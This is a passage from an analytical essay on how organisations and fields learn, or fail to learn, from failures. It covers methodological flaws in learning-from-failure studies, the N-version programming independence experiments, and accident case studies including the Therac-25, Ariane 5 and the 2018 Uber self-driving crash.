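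The statistical evidence for variety is less clear than the example. An airline with more events will almost always have more kinds of causes, and the two measures were highly correlated (0.82). When the researchers added the combined diversity score to the regression, the effect of the number of events fell by roughly half and lost statistical significance. The data therefore cannot fully separate the effect of the variety of accidents on learning from the effect of their number.

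The benefit of variety also applied mainly to specialists, airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Generalists, which had more mixed fleets, had fewer accidents and incidents as the industry's total mileage grew. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that generalists were learning partly from other airlines. But mileage is a poor measure of other airlines' accidents. It rises every year while aircraft and regulation also improve, and the researchers acknowledge that these improvements could explain the result.

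Baum and Dahlin (2007) measured learning from other companies more directly in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, which analysed the accident costs of the largest American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. They compared each railway's accident rate with its "aspiration level", the performance it would regard as satisfactory. Compared with railways close to that level, those further away in either direction benefited less from their own experience and more from that of other railways. The researchers suggest that a company performing about as expected refines what it already does, while one with surprising results searches more widely.

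*My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025), a later chapter by the same two researchers, found that railways learned more from others' accidents than from their own, largely because outside agencies turned those accidents into recommendations and regulations. This fits the history of steamboats, where research findings changed little in practice until Congress created an effective inspection service. Since both railway studies cover the same companies and years, the second does not independently confirm the first.

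### How the effect fades

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed a theory of forgetting from the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents, then tested it on every company that introduced an approved drug in the United States between 1997 and 2004. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* reports that 48 of the 146 companies had at least one serious error. An error could be a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new drug that regulators refused to approve, or a new boxed warning, which appears prominently on a drug's label.

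After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more scientific articles connected with new clinical trials. The researchers interpret this as a shift of attention from innovation to safety. The effect then weakened, and companies returned to other priorities, which led to further errors. Possible reasons the effect weakened include staff turnover, new executives, pressure from investors and a long period without trouble.

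Patents, tests and articles show what a company worked on, but not whether its drugs became safer. If serious errors tend to follow bursts of innovation, patent applications would probably have fallen from their peak even without the error. The study is stronger evidence that a scare temporarily changes a company's priorities than that the company learns to prevent the next error.

Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, built a computer simulation of this cycle. In their model, an error raises managers' attention to safety, which gradually increases the company's knowledge. As attention fades, the company loses knowledge and another error becomes more likely. In the model, companies that strongly emphasize safety may also learn less from failure because they have fewer failures. This could plausibly explain complacency,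 but it remains a hypothesis because the researchers used no new data.

### A flaw in the common method

Researchers who study organisations from the inside are often much less optimistic about learning from failure than those who analyse accident records. Tucker and Edmondson (2003) observed hospital nurses and concluded that hospitals were not learning from the problems their staff met every day. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, argue that part of the disagreement comes from a flaw in the usual regression. That regression relates an organisation's chance of failure to its running totals of earlier successes and failures. If organisations with more earlier failures are less likely to fail, researchers conclude that organisations learn from failure.

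The table below shows the problem in a made-up organisation that never learns. Its failure rate stays at one in three, and the failures are evenly spaced to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Attempt | Earlier successes | Earlier failures | Failure? (1 = yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
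| 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The linear equation that best fits these nine attempts is:

chance of failure = −1/6 + (1/2 × earlier successes) − (1 × earlier failures)

Taken literally, the estimates mean that each earlier failure cuts the chance of another by 100 percentage points, and each earlier success raises it by 50. This happens because, among attempts with the same number of earlier failures, the failure always comes last, when the count of successes is highest, so more successes seem to make failure more likely. But the overall failure rate does not rise as successes accumulate, so the coefficient on earlier failures must be negative to cancel the effect.

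Bennett and Snyder found the same pattern in simulated data where failures occurred at random. In one series of 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure, the regression estimated that every earlier failure lowered the chance of another by about three percentage points. That was impossible because the chance was fixed at 1%, but the estimate was still statistically significant by the usual test.

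Running totals also make that test unreliable, a difficulty statisticians call a unit root problem. Every chance fluctuation stays in a running total, so the total can drift a long way by chance alone, but the test assumes that the effects of chance fade over time. When there is no real effect, the test should find one about 5% of the time, but in the simulations it did so closer to half the time.

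The researchers then applied the usual regression to real liver transplants, counting a patient's death within a day as a failure. The results implied that transplant centres learned from failure. But when the researchers replaced the real outcomes with random ones, the apparent effect was about twice as large.

To fix this, they suggest counting only the failures in a fixed number of recent attempts. In simulated data, this method found no learning when there was none and recovered the correct effect when they built one in. It found no sign of learning in records of more than 111,000 American transplants from 1989 to 2011. After a patient died within a day, the next patient at the same centre was about 0.8 percentage points more likely than otherwise to die within a day. The average risk was about 1.1%. Deaths further back made no clear difference.

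The centres may still have learned. Bennett and Snyder looked back over only ten transplants, about three months at the average interval, so their test could have missed improvement at a centre that spent a year reviewing a death and changing its procedures. They also had no data on individual surgeons.

Strategy Science (2026), which published the paper, gave it a best-paper award. The award committee said the flaw had shaped the conclusions of an entire literature. Bennett and Snyder were more cautious. They did not reanalyse the earlier studies and wrote that their results do not necessarily refute those studies, because other controls or changes to the variables may have reduced the problem.

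The reliability of the earlier evidence depends on each study's design. Madsen and Desai used running totals of both successes and failures, so their comparison of the two is the most open to doubt. They allowed for knowledge fading over time, which may help a little, but an organisation that launches often would lose hardly any of its total between launches. Without a reanalysis, their 89% and 34% are weak evidence about how long lessons last.

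The objection applies less to the airline study. Bennett and Snyder list it among studies with a similar design, but Haunschild and Sullivan based their main results on a three-year window, which is close to the proposed remedy. The 2007 railway study used logarithms of operating and accident experience, which may have reduced the distortion without removing it. Its central finding is a difference between railways near their aspiration level and those further away, which the flaw does not obviously explain. The objection barely applies to the shifts in patents, testing and articles at drug companies, because these did not measure later failure.

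Staats and Gino (2013) found that heart surgeons did better after their own successes and worse after their own failures. This result is also harder to dismiss, because the flaw makes failure look helpful. It is consistent with psychological research on individuals. In *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice*, Fishbach (2026) concludes that people learn less from failure than from success, partly because failure hurts. An organisation may have an advantage here, since it can assign the investigation to someone other than the person who failed.

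### Luck after a bad year

Organisations can also seem to learn because of regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose 100 companies each have a 10% chance of an accident every year. About ten will have an accident this year, and only about one of them will have another next year. Accidents among those ten will have fallen by about 90%, although no company has changed anything.

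The mistake is clear from a comparison group, the 90 companies that had no accident this year. About nine of them will have one next year, which is also 10%. To show learning, a study would need to find that companies that had accidents do better afterward than similar companies that had none.

Madsen and Desai compared organisations with and without earlier failures, so this simple version of regression to the mean cannot explain their result. But the groups may have differed in other ways. For example, an organisation with no recorded failures may just be new to launching rockets, and new rockets are especially likely to fail.

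Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines that had suffered more single-cause accidents of one type later had fewer of that type. They considered regression to the mean but doubted that luck explained the decline, because accidents with several causes showed no such pattern. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, since luck may play a larger part in some types of accident than in others.

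They also checked their main results by comparing each airline with its own average. This removes lasting differences between airlines, such as routes with worse weather, but it does not correct for regression to the mean, because a spell that is bad by an airline's own standards will usually be followed by a better one.

The same caution applies to reforms. Congress passed the Steamboat Act of 1852 after an exceptionally deadly eight months, so deaths would probably have fallen somewhat even without it. The economists reduce this problem by using a long-term trend.

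### Lessons within one industry

These studies provide very little evidence on whether one field learns from another. They follow organisations that launch rockets, airlines, railways, drug companies and transplant centres, each within its own industry. Railways that learned from other railways shared much the same equipment, regulators and accident reports. A hospital studying a plane crash has none of these advantages and is probably more tempted to dismiss the crash as irrelevant.

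*Everybody Fails but Not Everybody Learns* (Dahlin and Chuang, 2025) collects research from more than a dozen settings. But evidence that several industries each learn from their own failures does not show that they learn from each other's. In *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*, Schulze, Barlow and Angus write that most of the positive evidence comes from settings where failures are rare and their causes fairly clear. They are uncertain whether failure also leads to learning in innovative work, where failures are common and hard to explain.

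To test whether lessons transfer between fields, researchers would have to follow a particular lesson from one field to another and compare groups that adopted it with similar groups that did not. The surgical checklist studies come closest, but they had no such comparison group.

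## Why do fields and organisations discount each other's failures?

Lessons often fail to cross from one field to another. Case studies suggest that the people who could use a lesson may never see it, or may see it and decide that it does not apply to them. That decision may be a way of avoiding bad news, but it can also be correct, since some practices that work well in one field do not work in another.

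### The clean-room fire

*Distancing Through Differencing*, a chapter by Cook and Woods on what keeps even very good organisations from learning, describes a chemical fire at a company that was effective by almost any standard. The company made high-technology products in a clean room, a workshop with filtered air. The fire started during maintenance on a processing machine. Safety systems detected it and put it out by shutting off the flow of reactants to the machine, and nobody was hurt.

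When the company investigated, it found that a very similar fire had happened earlier at one of its plants in another country. Managers, safety officers and workers had discounted that fire, pointing out that it had happened abroad, to people they considered less skilled and less careful than themselves. After the second fire, workers on another shift at the same plant likewise blamed the lower skill of the people who had been on duty.

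Some of these differences may have been real, but the staff missed that all these groups had to do dangerous maintenance on the same sort of machine, so a careful crew faced the same hazard as a careless one.

This kind of distancing is easy because no two accidents are identical, so anyone who looks for a difference will find one. It is also comforting, because accepting that an accident is relevant means accepting the danger and the extra work. A single case cannot show how common the habit is, but some employees in Drupsteen and Hasle's focus groups reasoned similarly.

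### Barriers that investigators have found

The remark "that couldn't happen to us" also appears in ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidelines that a European association of safety and reliability specialists compiled from accident inquiries and earlier research. The guidelines list two other reasons people fail to learn from outsiders. Companies and individuals keep failures quiet to protect their reputations, and written accounts lose much of the local context, as Carroll also observed. According to ESReDA, these obstacles exist between sites of the same firm and between firms, and are greater still between industries.

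The nuclear industry has several international bodies for exchanging experience, yet two of ESReDA's main examples come from that industry. One is Three Mile Island, whose precursors included incidents at Beznau in Switzerland in 1974 and at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 1977.

The other example is the Fukushima accident of 2011. Overheated nuclear fuel can react with steam to produce hydrogen, which explodes if enough collects. Most American and European plants had used devices for many years that turn the hydrogen back into water before it reaches a dangerous level. The Japanese operator and regulator had not adopted them, and hydrogen explosions severely damaged several of the plant's buildings. A known remedy had failed to spread, but we can't tell from that alone whether the reason was distancing, cost or inertia, since any of them could have had the same result.

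Investigators can also make a lesson easier to dismiss by ending their analysis too early. *Learning From Organizational Experience* (Carroll, Rudolph and Hatakenaka, 2002) describes an inquiry at an American nuclear plant after a worker changing light bulbs fell ten feet through the roof of a shed. The investigators saw signs that workers there habitually took risks. The most senior of the three workers had told the others that they would love the job because it was "kind of tight up there". But the report concluded that the accident happened because the worker, the person in charge and the supervisor had not followed the safety manual. A manager at another plant could reply that his own staff follow the manual, even if they take the same risks.

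Investigators' expectations also affect what they find. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel sums this up as "What You Look For Is What You Find". An investigator trained to look for broken parts will tend to report a broken part, and that report will interest only people who use the same part.

Many failures never reach a formal record. Besides fear of blame, ESReDA mentions fear that lawyers will use a report in court, and bonuses that reward staff for a low accident rate. Sanne (2008), in *Incident reporting or storytelling*, did fieldwork among Swedish railway maintenance technicians to find out why they reported so few incidents and what part informal storytelling played in their work. Technicians can pass on a lesson by telling colleagues a story, but engineers at other companies then have no record to find.

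Even a good report may go to someone who cannot act on it. In a study of Swedish railways that ESReDA summarises, Cedergren found that almost one in five of the accident board's recommendations led to no corrective action. His interviewees said some recommendations fell outside the recipient's authority and others were too vague. The investigators knew too little about how the organisations they addressed divided their work, and this problem is likely to be worse when the recipient belongs to a different field.

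Fields do sometimes learn from each other's failures. When the US Chemical Safety Board investigated a refinery, it adopted the approach that the *Columbia* investigators had used to study NASA as an organisation. The Board could do this because the approach applied to any organisation and did not depend on details of the shuttle.

ESReDA's guidelines illustrate these barriers but do not measure how often each occurs, so they cannot show which one matters most. Drupsteen also belonged to the group that wrote them, so the guidelines are not fully independent of her research.

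### Professions as separate "thought worlds"

In a 1992 study of new products at large companies, Deborah Dougherty found that departments inhabited different "thought worlds", each with its own knowledge and its own sense of which problems mattered. Carroll and colleagues apply the idea to learning from accidents. They argue that people in different thought worlds can learn from each other only when they have experiences and points of reference in common, which they can build up by working together, reviewing events together or exchanging staff. A report sent from one profession to another doesn't give its readers that common experience.

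Differences in vocabulary are one obstacle. Many machine learning researchers use "robustness" to mean that a model keeps working when its inputs change, while a structural engineer may use it to mean that a building survives the loss of a column. Readers can easily miss a relevant report because they searched for the wrong term, or misread it because a familiar term has a different meaning there.

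Professions also examine different things after an accident. Suppose a factory robot strikes a worker who has stepped inside its fence to clear a jam. A component engineer may find that all the sensors work, and a programmer may find that the code meets its specification. A system safety engineer would ask why the robot could move while someone was inside the fence. The first two can truthfully report that nothing failed in their part of the system, so their colleagues elsewhere will see no failure to learn from.

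Fields also differ in what they accept as proof. A bearing engineer can run hundreds of bearings until they wear out and calculate a failure rate. Some computer scientists prefer a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and machine learning researchers usually rely on average scores over many test cases. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme requires a signed record of the actual weld and accepts none of these in its place. Each standard suits the work it was designed for, but people who are used to one can see another field's evidence as guesswork or paperwork.

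Professional rewards probably add to the problem. Carroll and colleagues write that engineers in the early nuclear industry saw a plant as a finite project. They expected it to run once they had built it and removed the initial faults, and they paid little attention to minor problems there or at other plants unless production suffered. By 2002 a typical nuclear plant was identifying more than 2,000 problems a year, about 90% of which it would once have ignored. Researchers may have similar priorities, since a new method usually makes a better publication than evidence that an old accident bears on a current design. This explanation is plausible but harder to document than the history of the nuclear plants.

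Accident records are also scattered across industries. Civil aviation has an international accident database, the nuclear industry has several, and Europe keeps separate ones for major industrial accidents and hydrogen accidents. This works for people who already know which industry has had their problem. A programmer whose warning display has misled its users might learn much from Three Mile Island, but would have little reason to search a nuclear database.

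### Software as an exception, and software as hardware

Software engineers and engineers in older fields discount each other's failures. Programmers are right that code does not rust, crack or burst, but some go too far and conclude that they have little to learn from the history of mechanical failures. Some of those failures had causes unrelated to the materials. For example, boiler operators overrode their safety devices, and people can override a computer's safety checks in the same way.

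Safety engineers have made the opposite mistake by treating a program as one more component with a failure rate. A pump may work for years before it wears out, and replacing it with a new one of the same design fixes the problem. A fault in a program is there from the first day, is present in every copy, and causes a failure whenever a certain input or sequence of events occurs. Hazard analyses that consider only failures of the computer's hardware can therefore miss the main danger, as happened with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients fatal overdoses in the 1980s.

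Leveson (2020) argues in *Safety III* that safety specialists also misjudge one another. Hollnagel contrasts Safety-I, the conventional effort to prevent accidents, with Safety-II, which aims to make systems resilient. Leveson replies that his account of Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. She is defending her own discipline, so her claim is not conclusive. If she is right, some people have rejected safety engineering because of an inaccurate description of it.

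### When an imported lesson is wrong

The best defence of discounting another field's failures is that a method can be excellent in one field and misleading in another. One example is redundancy, which means giving a system more components than it needs so that it can survive the loss of one. An aircraft might have three computers that calculate the same result, with a voter that accepts whatever at least two of them agree on.

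Suppose each computer has a probability *p* of failing on a given flight, and the failures are independent, meaning that one failure does not make another more or less likely. The system fails if two or three of the computers fail:

chance of system failure = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the system fails about 3 times in a million flights. A single computer would fail more than 300 times as often.

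Three copies of the same program give no protection against a programming mistake, because all three contain it. In N-version programming, separate programmers instead write several versions from the same specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate, suggested that voting among such versions might produce highly reliable software with less testing and at lower cost. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a study led by David Eckhardt of NASA, traces the idea to the success of redundant hardware. Hardware failures can be independent because they come from physical wear, but it does not follow that design mistakes will be independent too.

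Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch a missile, based on 241 yes-or-no conditions. The students tested their own work, and each version then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 typical inputs. Knight and Leveson kept this test short and gave each version different inputs to avoid filtering out the shared faults they wanted to study. They then ran every version on a million inputs chosen to resemble what Boeing staff expected the program to receive in real use.

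The programs were good by ordinary standards. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 700 in a million. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If all 27 had failed independently at the average rate, that would have happened on only about 170. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written about four years later, Knight and Leveson also gave figures for three versions voting together, along with results from the NASA study, which used 20 versions of another program. The last column below applies the formula for independent failures to the average rates. Those figures are, if anything, slightly too high, because some versions were much better than others.

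| Failures per million inputs | One version, on average | Three versions voting | Three versions, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 700 | 40 | About 1.5 |
| NASA | 6,000 | 200 | About 110 |

Voting cut failures by a factor of about 17 in the first experiment and 30 in the second. However, an engineer using the formula for independent failures would have underestimated the voting system's failures by a factor of about 27 in the first experiment and about two in the second. The engineer could not have told from the formula which error to expect.

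Knight and Leveson found that many of the joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs, but were triggered by the same input. If a specification contains an awkward case, such as three points that lie on a straight line, one programmer may forget it and another may use the wrong formula for it. Both programs will then fail on that case. Versions written by a student with no professional experience and a participant with more than ten years of it failed together in this way.

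A small shared weakness is enough to remove most of the benefit of redundancy. Take the three computers that each fail once in 1,000 flights, and suppose that a fraction *s* of those failures comes from a cause that disables all three at once. The chance of system failure is then approximately:

*sp* + 3[(1 − *s*)*p*]²

| Share of failures with a common cause | System failures per million flights |
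|---|---|
| 0% | 3 |
| 1% | 13 |
| 10% | 102 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

With a share of only 10%, the system fails about 34 times as often as the formula for independent failures predicts. Adding more copies would hardly help, because the first term, *sp*, does not depend on the number of copies.

Hardware engineers have the same problem when one event disables every backup, as the tsunami at Fukushima did to most of the plant's emergency generators. The full lesson from hardware is therefore that redundancy works well when failures are close to independent. Advocates of N-version programming recognised this condition and expected separate programmers to meet it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify that expectation when very high reliability is required.

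### A test for a sound dismissal

Avizienis and several of his former students dismissed the 1986 experiment by pointing to differences between it and their own work. Knight and Leveson replied by examining whether each difference could explain the joint failures.

| Difference the critics cited | How it might affect joint failures | Knight and Leveson's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Too little testing | More tests might have removed the shared faults | A study by Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch them |
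| A small program with a short specification | A larger task might lead to more varied designs | Both programs were small, and the critics' longer specification prescribed algorithms, which left less room for variety |
| No strict rules on communication | Programmers might have passed on mistakes | The rules were the same, and every set of joint failures involved versions from both universities |
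| Students working on a class project | Paid, full-time programmers might make different mistakes | The critics also used students, and pay offers no obvious protection against making the same mistake |

This is one side's account of a bitter dispute, and Leveson co-wrote the testing study that she and Knight cite. The NASA study is stronger evidence because its programmers followed a method close to the critics' own, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team that analysed the results. That team also found that the failures were not independent.

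Some of the critics' objections were reasonable. More thorough testing might have removed the shared faults, and only evidence could show whether it would have. The complaint about a "casual programming process" was weaker. Like the clean-room workers' remarks about less skilled colleagues abroad, it criticised the people involved without explaining how better ones would have avoided the failure.

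The dispute suggests that people should dismiss another group's failure only if the difference they cite bears on the mechanism that caused it. They should be able to say what that mechanism was, which conditions it needed, and why at least one of those conditions is missing from their own system.

By this test, a programmer can ignore a warning about metal fatigue, because a program contains no metal, but not an accident in which operators switched off a safety device that slowed them down, because users can also switch off safety features in software. The clean-room staff fail the test because chemicals can still catch fire in a different country. A Japanese nuclear plant could have justified doing without the hydrogen devices only by showing that hydrogen could not build up there, or that something else would remove it. People who claim that AI is too new for older lessons to apply would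 have to give the same kind of explanation.

The same test applies to borrowing. Before adopting another field's remedy, engineers should ask what makes it work and whether their own system provides it. Redundancy depends on failures being nearly independent, and Knight and Leveson showed that separate programmers do not guarantee this. They objected to relying on several versions of a program for extreme reliability, such as American regulators' limit of about one failure in a billion flight hours for an airliner's critical systems. They did not tell engineers to stop using several versions, and they said that their result might not extend to other programs.

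The test is harder to use when nobody knows the mechanism. An investigation that ends with "the worker did not follow the manual" gives outsiders almost nothing to compare with their own situation. After the loss of the *Thresher*, the Navy dealt with every plausible cause. Few organisations can do that for every accident they hear about, so they have to choose which ones to examine closely. The severity of the possible harm is a better basis for that choice than their similarity to the other organisation.

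## Which known lessons did software and robotics have to learn again?

Software and robotics teams have learned through their own failures what another field, or even their own company, already knew. Three of these lessons are that software that is safe in one machine may be unsafe in another, that people supervise automation badly, and that a successful demonstration is weak evidence of reliability in actual use.

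### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) for treating cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, no official body ever investigated the accidents, so the fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), draws on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

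The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong. The beam struck a target to produce X-rays, which then passed through a filter that absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on without the filter in place, the patient would receive a huge dose.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which block a dangerous action until conditions are safe. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. It also reused program routines from the Therac-20 and the older Therac-6.

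On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected the mistake. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, but the program checked for changes only during the first part of that time. A fast correction could therefore move the turntable to the electron position while the beam stayed at its X-ray setting.

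The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, because the beam had overwhelmed its detectors. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed and the patient was hit again. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. He died five months after the accident. On 11 April the same thing happened to another patient at the centre, who died within three weeks.

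The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the malfunction at will. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until he told them how fast to type.

A physicist at the University of Chicago then looked for the same fault in his Therac-20. Its fuses had blown as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it, and he found that the students' unusual ways of editing triggered the bug. The same bug had killed patients in Texas, but the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so in Chicago it had only blown fuses.

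AECL had dismissed earlier reports. In June 1985, after a patient in Georgia suffered burns, the hospital's physicist asked whether the beam could come on without being spread properly, and the company's engineers told him it could not. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the next month, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It modified the switch and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed burns that December, this claim helped persuade the hospital that the machine had not caused them. AECL told both Yakima and Tyler that it knew of no similar injuries.

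The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and gave, without justification, a probability of 1 in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy.

AECL finally added hardware safeguards in 1987. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended its procedures to cover software. From 1990, American law also required hospitals to report serious incidents with medical devices. Before then, only manufacturers and importers had to report them, and a government study found that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

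### Ariane 5

In July 1993 Leveson and Turner warned engineers that reusing software does not make a new system safe. The first Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. On 4 June 1996 the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the rocket's loss to a routine that aligned the guidance unit before launch. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could quickly restart a countdown they had stopped at the last moment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but engineers kept it so that the two rockets would use the same software.

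The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 4's path kept the number within that limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number exceeded it. The guidance unit treated the error as a hardware fault and shut itself down. Its backup had just done the same, because it ran identical software. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

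Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but they protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They thought the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the guidance unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it.

The engineers had planned to include the real guidance units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they chose software models instead, partly because test signals could not match the units' precision. The Board called their reasons "technically valid" but concluded that the engineers had relied too much on separate tests and on the unit's record on Ariane 4. A ground test with simulated signals for the new flight path would have exposed the fault.

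The Board's 14 recommendations included switching off the alignment routine at lift-off, putting flight-path data into specifications and tests, and bringing in outside reviewers. The Board also wanted engineers to assume software was faulty until the best available methods showed otherwise, reversing the assumption behind the design.

*The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (Leveson, 2004) compares five losses or serious failures in space between 1996 and 2000, including Ariane 5. In most of them, the software worked as designed but the design was wrong for the system. The Mars Polar Lander's software, for example, probably treated a brief sensor signal from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors could produce such a signal, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. Leveson found that system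 safety textbooks covered principles that could prevent such failures, but that software engineers almost never learned them.

### Thirty years after the Therac-25

In 2017 Leveson returned to the factors behind the Therac-25 accidents and assessed how far practice had improved.

| Factor in the accidents | Position in 2017, according to Leveson |
|---|---|
| Overconfidence in software | Engineers still often replaced hardware safeguards with software |
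| Confusing reliability with safety | Standards still focused on whether software met its requirements, although most accidents came from flawed requirements |
| Few checks or records | Records had become common, but companies struggled to spot growing risks in them |
| Unrealistic risk estimates | Many industries still left out whatever they could not easily quantify |
| Weak investigations | Investigators still tended to blame operators and miss deeper causes |
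| Poor software engineering | The old methods were obsolete, but teams still often wrote specifications late and made designs too complex |
| Trust in reused software | Still widespread |
| Controls that put ease before safety | Equipment was better, but some new systems let operators turn off alarms without showing that they were off |
| Weak oversight | The FDA responded well at first, but its later work on medical software was weak |

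The clearest gains are in tools and record-keeping, while the mistakes in judgement persist. This is one expert's assessment, however, and Leveson bases much of it on her experience of investigating accidents, where companies that learned the lessons would seldom appear. Her review also gives no accident rates, so it shows that the old mistakes still occur, but not whether they are as common as they were in the 1980s.

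### People who supervise automation

Airlines had learned by the 1970s that automation can fail while a capable crew is distracted. In December 1972 the pilots of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were busy with a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot was no longer holding their altitude. The plane crashed in the Florida Everglades.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained that such problems were likely to recur because automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which is often the hardest part. The operator may have little to do but watch, yet must take over when the system fails (Human Factors 101, *The Ironies of Automation*, 2020).

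Later research found the same problem among air traffic controllers and people monitoring simulated industrial systems. Psychologists call it automation complacency, a decline in performance when people do not watch an automated system closely enough. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so people supervising a more reliable system can be less attentive.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

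| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, but did not predict that she would enter the car's path |
| 1.2 | The system recognised the danger and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow gently |
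| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel at 39 mph |

Several design choices contributed. Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also did not treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a likely goal for a pedestrian, although the company trained its operators to expect this.

Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. The delay gave the operator time to act, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system did not brake hard to soften the impact. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking because the Volvo's radar could interfere with the test equipment.

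These choices left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. Uber's test cars had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. In autumn 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two operators, according to Fortune (2019).

The operator on the night of the crash had completed the same route 73 times with the automation on. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the collision.

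Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no manager responsible solely for safety. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. Even so, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed half of them and retrained the rest.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

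Uber's operator had broken a clear rule, so there is some basis for blaming her. But the NTSB concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. A company that relies on someone to do this should expect lapses. Uber's main precautions were training, a phone ban and an instruction to keep hands and feet hovering over the controls. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea to such remedies, which can make the original problem worse.

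Uber stopped its road tests after the crash and resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and a camera triggered a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Engineers removed the braking delay and revised the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. They also changed the radar frequency so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

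In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. However, Uber was testing its own fix on an accident its engineers already understood. Separate tests in Britain give stronger support for leaving the Volvo system on, because a standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

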